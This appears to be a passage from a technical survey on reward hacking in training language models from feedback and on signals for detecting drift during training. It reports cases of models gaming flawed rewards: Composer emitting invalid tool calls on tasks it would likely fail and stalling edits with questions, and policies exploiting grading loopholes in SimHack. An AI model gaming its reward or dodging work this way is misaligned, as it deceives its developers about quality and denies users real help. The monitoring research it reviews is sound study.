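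In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward applied only when the model's Nerdy personality was switched on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for fine-tuning, which strengthened the tendency. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and it used such words more than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

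This is a real example of the repeated-training loop described in the theory sections, with a symptom that was trivial but easy to count. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. Doing both makes sense in practice, but it leaves unclear how much of the habit came from reusing outputs and how much came from the original reward.

Retraining much faster does not remove this kind of error. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Composer model from users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that almost all the samples therefore come from the current policy. In a user trial, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, but training still exposed two faults in the reward.

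The first fault was that the team discarded invalid tool calls from the data, so Composer was never penalised for them. Failed attempts at hard tasks did make it less likely to try them properly, so it began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The second fault was that Composer could not be penalised for code it did not write. It put off risky edits by asking questions, and the share of responses with edits fell until the team changed the reward. Fresh samples help when a reward model is out of date, but these rewards were wrong on any data. Frequent updates did let the team see the results early.

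A fault in the reward can lead to a collapse in performance. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes a run in which invalid formats were meant to earn zero reward. Performance levelled off at 74.5%, then began to collapse at epoch 42 as formatting problems appeared. The software that read the agent's output silently repaired some malformed text, so the policy still earned reward for it and produced more. The developers later fixed the training system as well, so the reward may not have been the only cause.

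### What developers' accounts can establish

Accounts like these show that a failure can happen in a real system, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Developers tend to write about failures that the public has already noticed, as with GPT-4o, or for which they have a fix to present. Nie and colleagues, unusually, report every version they deployed after launch. One of those eight versions clearly failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 53%. The count also excludes candidates that never reached users.

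These failures are easier to observe than to diagnose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to them, lists three faults that can each make training reward rise while performance on separate tests falls: the policy drifts too far from its reference, the loss includes text from tools, or the prompt template differs between training and testing. Only the first is a problem of feedback between policy and reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) attributes a quick collapse to splitting long interactions into several training samples, which then shared most of their text.

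Developers usually apply several remedies at once, so a stable run afterwards does not show which ones were necessary. *JustRL* (2025) found that a simple recipe trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model steadily, without the schedules and resets that other projects had adopted to control instability. The paper says its results do not show which of those techniques solve instability and which cause it.

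Randomised trials are the most informative part of this record because they compare models that differ in one known respect. Meta's trials of prompt age and of the weight on hearts did this, although they measured only what users did over a short period. To diagnose a failed release, a developer could also ask people to judge the failed policy's responses and compare their judgements with the reward model's scores. If the scores no longer predicted the kind of feedback the reward model was trained on, distribution shift would be the likely cause. If they still predicted it, as the trials of GPT-4o suggest they did in that case, the developer would need a different kind of feedback, because more of the same kind would repeat the error.

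## Tests of signals for detecting drift during training

The reward curve often looked healthy in the failures described above, so developers need another warning signal. A useful signal raises an alarm before the damage is serious and raises none in healthy runs. It can be judged by its precision (the share of alarms that are right), recall (the share of failures that raise an alarm) and lead time (the number of training steps between the alarm and the fall in quality). Studies of training from feedback seldom measure all three. Their usual evidence is a plot in which a signal rises at about the time outputs get worse.

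| What it watches | Signal | Can reveal | Can miss | Evidence on accuracy and lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | KL divergence from the reference policy | runaway drift | reward errors close to the reference policy | the safe distance differs between reward models |
| Policy | entropy, the average of $-\log \pi$ over the policy's own tokens | repetitive or increasingly random output | varied output of poor quality | looked normal in Microsoft's runs while extreme ratios spread |
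| Policy | tails of the importance ratios, or effective sample size | samples that no longer match the current policy | faults in the reward | mismatch rose as accuracy collapsed, with no clear lead |
| Reward model | ensemble disagreement | responses that members score differently | errors that all members share | followed reward error with 7-billion-parameter members, but hardly with smaller ones |
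| Reward model | distance from the starting model's responses in the reward model's internal representation | unusual kinds of response | errors on ordinary-looking responses | flagged responses lie clearly apart; no measured lead time |
| Reward model | change in score after controlled edits | scores that depend more on style than on content | exploits for which nobody has designed an edit | the published figures for games and robots predate the edits |
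| True quality | fresh human labels on current outputs | disagreement between people and the reward model | faults that raters overlook | about 125 comparisons for a ten-point fall, after it has happened |

### Watching the policy

The simplest test for drift is a threshold on KL divergence, but the right threshold depends on the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula, halving the damage coefficient $b$ quadruples the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks. A threshold that suits one reward model can therefore be far too strict or too lenient for another, and estimating $b$ requires measuring true reward.

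Practitioners rely on rules of thumb. The example code in *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) prints a warning when KL divergence passes 0.5. How strict that threshold is depends on whether the software reports the sum over all tokens or the average per token. A 200-token response that drifts by 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 2 nats, so it triggers the warning only if the software reports the sum. Ackermann and colleagues' policies moved as far as about 80 nats and still improved.

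The same guide recommends lowering the learning rate when clipping affects more than 30% of tokens or when the average importance ratio is regularly outside the range 0.5 to 2. The average ratio is a weak signal, though, because its expected value is 1 however much the two policies differ. Effective sample size avoids this problem because it depends on the squared ratios.

von Csefalvay also suggests investigating any change of more than 30% in mean response length, and writes that such changes often come hundreds of steps before more obvious failures, but gives no data. Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate experiments offer a partial check. Response length surged around step 100, about 200 steps before accuracy collapsed. But length had also surged in the runs that their schedule kept stable, so the surge alone did not distinguish a run that would fail from one that would not.

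### Watching the reward model

Ensemble disagreement cannot reveal errors that every member shares. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead look for outputs that are unusual in a reward model's internal representation. They train the reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a short vector (128 numbers in their best setting) and penalises information that does not help predict preferences.

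Their Cluster Separation Index (CSI) compares the vectors of the policy's current responses with those of responses from before reinforcement learning. An algorithm groups the current responses into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$, and

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i| \, d_i,$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of responses in a cluster and $d_i$ is the distance from its centre to the nearest response from the starting model. If 1,000 responses form a single cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 500. If 100 of them then move to a new cluster at a distance of 6, it rises to 1,050. The index grows with the number of responses, so each check has to use the same number.

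In a training run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared at the same time, and they included most of the responses that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimised. Miao and colleagues found similar jumps when they generated responses to prompts from 16 datasets, though these were not 16 independent training runs. They report no precision, recall or lead time, and acknowledge that the method has some latency.

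The index can miss scattered outliers. The published pseudocode treats all the responses that fit no cluster as one more cluster, so unusual responses on opposite sides of the normal range can average out to a centre in the middle of it. The index also requires a reward model with the bottleneck, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were not reliably overoptimised. A developer can still train the policy against an ordinary reward model and use the one with the bottleneck for monitoring, as in this run.

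*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* replaces the clusters with a distance for each response,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)},$$

where $s$ is the response's vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. This Mahalanobis distance measures deviations relative to normal variation. A deviation of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but as only 0.5 where it is 2. Outliers no longer cancel, and the calculation is cheap enough to run during training.

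The researchers tested the distance on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking, meaning that they exploited faults in the reward, lay much further from the starting model's responses than others did. But GPT-4 was looking for common patterns of hacking, so it would have labelled any kind it did not recognise as normal. A good but unfamiliar answer could also lie far from the starting model's responses and raise a false alarm.

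### Testing the reward model with edits

Another approach is to edit a response and see how its score changes. *RubricRobustness* describes a tool that takes answers that an AI grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text. *Judge Reliability Harness* covers both edits that change a response's meaning, which should change its score, and edits that preserve the meaning, which should not. Its preliminary experiments covered four AI judges and four benchmarks. Both tools test a grader at a single point in time.

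To detect drift, a developer would repeat the edits on responses from successive checkpoints. Early in training, for example, deleting a key fact might lower the score by 0.8 and removing the headings by 0.1. If the figures later become 0.3 and 0.5, the scores of current responses depend more on headings than on facts, and the developer would have reason to check whether the responses have really improved.

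Evaluator Stress Tests use controlled edits to detect reward hacking, but their published accuracy in games and robot control comes from an earlier method. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reported 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for a combination of six detectors, none of which uses edits. A later version of the paper, retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, gives the same two figures.

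The six detectors would also be hard to transfer to language models. Two compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which developers training from human feedback cannot observe directly. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other small environments. Shihab and colleagues used these labels both to choose the detection thresholds, by cross-validation, and to measure accuracy.

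Precision also depends on how common hacking is. If a fifth of the labelled episodes contained hacking, the reported figures imply that the detectors wrongly flagged 5.6% of the other episodes. If only 1% of episodes contained hacking and the error rates stayed the same, about 13% of alarms would be correct.

### Checking true quality with fresh labels

Some failures don't show up in the scores, so someone has to check the responses themselves. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, consider static benchmarks insufficient. A reward model can stay accurate on a fixed set of old responses after it has become unreliable on new ones, as Nie and colleagues showed in their tests of ageing reward models.

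A label audit is more direct. Raters compare pairs of responses from the current policy, and the developer calculates how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the raters prefer. Reward models start well below 100% on this measure. The ordinary reward model in Miao and colleagues' experiments agreed with people on 73.6% of helpfulness comparisons, 72.3% of harmlessness comparisons and 65.4% of comparisons from an unfamiliar dataset.

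How many comparisons does it take to notice a fall from 75% to 65%? For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the usual approximation gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} + 0.842\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35}}{0.75 - 0.65}\right)^2 \approx 124,$$

or about 125 fresh comparisons. A fall to 70% would take about 480. The drop from 72.5% to 57.2% that Nie and colleagues measured over one batch would take fewer than 60. These figures assume that the developer already knows the starting accuracy precisely. If the 75% also comes from a small sample, detecting the ten-point fall takes about 260 comparisons before the change and 260 after it.

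An audit every 100 steps would use 1,250 comparisons in a 1,000-step run. It would detect a sudden ten-point fall about 75 steps later on average, plus the time raters need, and would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy run. Lowering the false-alarm rate of each audit to 1% cuts that chance to about 10%, but raises the comparisons needed per audit to about 200.

Agreement between the reward model and raters can fall even if the reward model has not become worse, because training can make a policy's responses more alike and therefore harder to rank. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a perfectly calibrated reward model agrees with raters 75% of the time when the score gap is 1.1, but only 65% when it is 0.62. A developer can allow for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that the score gaps predict.

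Comparing pairs of responses from the current policy can also miss an error. If the reward model overrates a confident tone and every response has adopted one, the undeserved bonus cancels out within each pair. Comparing current responses with the starting model's reveals the error. If the scores predict a 75% win rate for the current policy but people choose it only 65% of the time, training has improved quality less than the reward suggests. About 125 comparisons are again enough to detect the difference. Neither kind of audit helps when raters share the reward model's error, as they often did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

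### The cost of checking many signals

Frequent checks produce false alarms even when each one is reliable. With 20 signals, 1,000 checks of each and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, a healthy run produces

$$20 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 20$$

false alarms on average. Correlation between successive checks leaves this average unchanged, but it bunches the alarms into fewer episodes.

Reducing the average to one false alarm per run requires a false alarm rate of 0.005% per check. For a signal with normally distributed noise, that means raising the threshold from 3.1 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, which makes smaller real changes harder to detect. Requiring two alarms in a row at the 3.1 threshold would cut the average to 0.02 false alarms per run if successive checks were independent. But KL divergence and response length change slowly, so their false alarms often last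 for several checks and the reduction would be smaller.

Developers can also use easily computed signals to trigger a label audit instead of stopping the run. Twenty false alarms would then require 2,500 comparisons, and if the audit has a 5% false-alarm rate, about one of the 20 audits would wrongly confirm a problem. This works only if the developer knows the signals' false-alarm rate. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent checks in healthy runs with no alarms. A detector fitted before training can also lose accuracy as the model changes.

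### Predicting reward hacking before training

In *SimHack* (October 2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva try to predict, before a run begins, when reward hacking will take over. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. A simulator learns from a few recorded runs and then predicts the onset for a new combination of starting model, prompt order, learning rate and number of answers per prompt.

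The simulator does not model the network's weights. For each prompt it tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It estimates the initial probabilities by sampling answers from the starting model, then repeatedly draws simulated answers and updates the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack relative to "anything else". If $\Delta_t$ is the change in one of these log-odds since the start, the update is roughly

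$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \Delta_t + b_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate. $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the answers just drawn and on their rewards relative to other answers to the same prompt, as in GRPO. The simulator learns from the recorded runs how strongly an answer to one prompt affects behaviour on the others, which lets a hack spread between prompts.

For example, a prompt might have a 20% chance of a correct answer, a 1% chance of a hack and a 79% chance of any other response. If training raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 and of a hack by 5, both relative to the other responses, the chance of a hack rises to 53%, while the chance of a correct answer falls slightly to about 19%.

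Deng and colleagues recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, with more than 19 million answers. They had left one of two known loopholes in the grading. A policy could earn full reward with weak tests of its own in one environment, and by fitting only the visible examples in the other. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the predictions with real runs:

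| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes | Loss on the early-onset estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 | 0.079 |
| Five real runs of each target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 | 0.083 |

The last column scores predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, with a heavier penalty for predicting it too late. SimHack's advantage nearly disappears on this score, and it did worse than the real runs on three of the eight recipes. This matters because a cautious developer cares more about an unusually early onset than about the median onset.

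Even five real runs predicted the median of five other runs poorly, because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe. One of the eight recipes shows zero error for both methods, probably because hacking never took over and the evaluation recorded the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9%.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four prompt orders and tested them in real training. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four baseline orders, and the share of correct answers without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms before onset. This is stronger evidence than prediction error alone, since the simulator helped to choose training recipes that worked better. The chosen orders delayed hacking but did not remove the loophole that allowed it.

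Starting models that hacked more often in the experiments did not always reach onset sooner. Sampling more answers per prompt could make onset earlier. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being a hack, a group of 16 contains at least one hack 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 does 6.2% of the time. Training on easy prompts first also led to earlier onset than many other orders.

Screening recipes this way can save a lot of computation. The ten small runs take about 133 GPU-hours and a single run of the larger model takes about 49, so screening saves computation after about three avoided runs, not counting the computation used to sample the starting model.

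However, the conditions were favourable because the loopholes were known, automatic checks labelled each hack, and the new recipes drew on the same pool of prompts. The rewards also came from code rather than a learned reward model. Overoptimisation of a learned reward has no equally clear label, and quality may decline gradually with no single step marking the onset. A developer could still apply the approach by using regular label audits to record when quality falls in small runs, but the SimHack experiments did not test this.

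### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to stop training. Miao and colleagues propose an automatic rule that ends training when the latest change in CSI exceeds ten times the average of earlier changes, but they show no results from using it. The rule suits sudden jumps. If CSI rises by the same amount at every check, the ratio stays at 1 and training never stops. Even if the change doubles every time, the rule doesn't end training until the eleventh check, when the change is 1,024 times as large as the first.

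Rolling back undoes recent damage, but the same failure is likely to return unless something else changes. Liang and colleagues' acceptance test, which restores the previous weights after a doubtful update, is the most direct evidence that rolling back can help. OpenAI dealt with a harmful release of GPT-4o by returning to the earlier version, but this did not test an automatic alarm.

Zhang and colleagues prevented collapse by lowering the learning rate, but they were studying mismatch between sampling and training software. A lower rate slows the policy's move towards responses that a reward model overrates, but it does not change which policy maximises the objective. Raising the KL coefficient changes that optimal policy, although Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

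When the reward model is out of date, collecting labels and retraining it addresses the cause. This worked for Wolf and colleagues, but they retrained on a fixed schedule rather than in response to an alarm. Their results also suggest combining retraining with a rollback of the policy, since a new reward model did not repair a damaged policy.

A signal can also act as a continuous penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports GPT-4 comparisons of Llama2-7B policies trained with and without a penalty on Mahalanobis distance. The penalised policy won 28.2% of comparisons and lost 24.2% on helpfulness, and won 39.2% and lost 16.3% on harmlessness. The rest were ties. In games and other small environments, Shihab and colleagues reduced the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6%, with a 9.1% loss in performance. They warn that changing data and the consequences of false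 alarms make these trade-offs harder in practice.

### Evidence across laboratories and at large scale

None of these signals appears to have passed a test in which another laboratory set the threshold in advance and applied it to large production runs. The CSI experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Mahalanobis distance experiments up to 8 billion, and the SimHack experiments up to 4 billion. Accounts from production cover larger operations, but each is limited to one company's systems, and Microsoft's does not report how many false alarms occurred.

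Success on a few runs would leave a signal's accuracy very uncertain. If a signal detected all of ten failures and raised no alarm in ten healthy runs, its true recall could still be as low as 74% and its false alarm rate as high as 26%, each at 95% confidence. A convincing test therefore needs dozens of runs, including healthy ones, with the alarm thresholds fixed beforehand.

Deng and colleagues plan to release their 325 recorded runs, which would let other groups compare signals on the same coding tasks. A similar collection for learned rewards would need human labels throughout training. Collecting 125 comparisons at each of ten checkpoints in 20 runs would require 25,000 in total, far fewer than were obtained from the rankings for InstructGPT.
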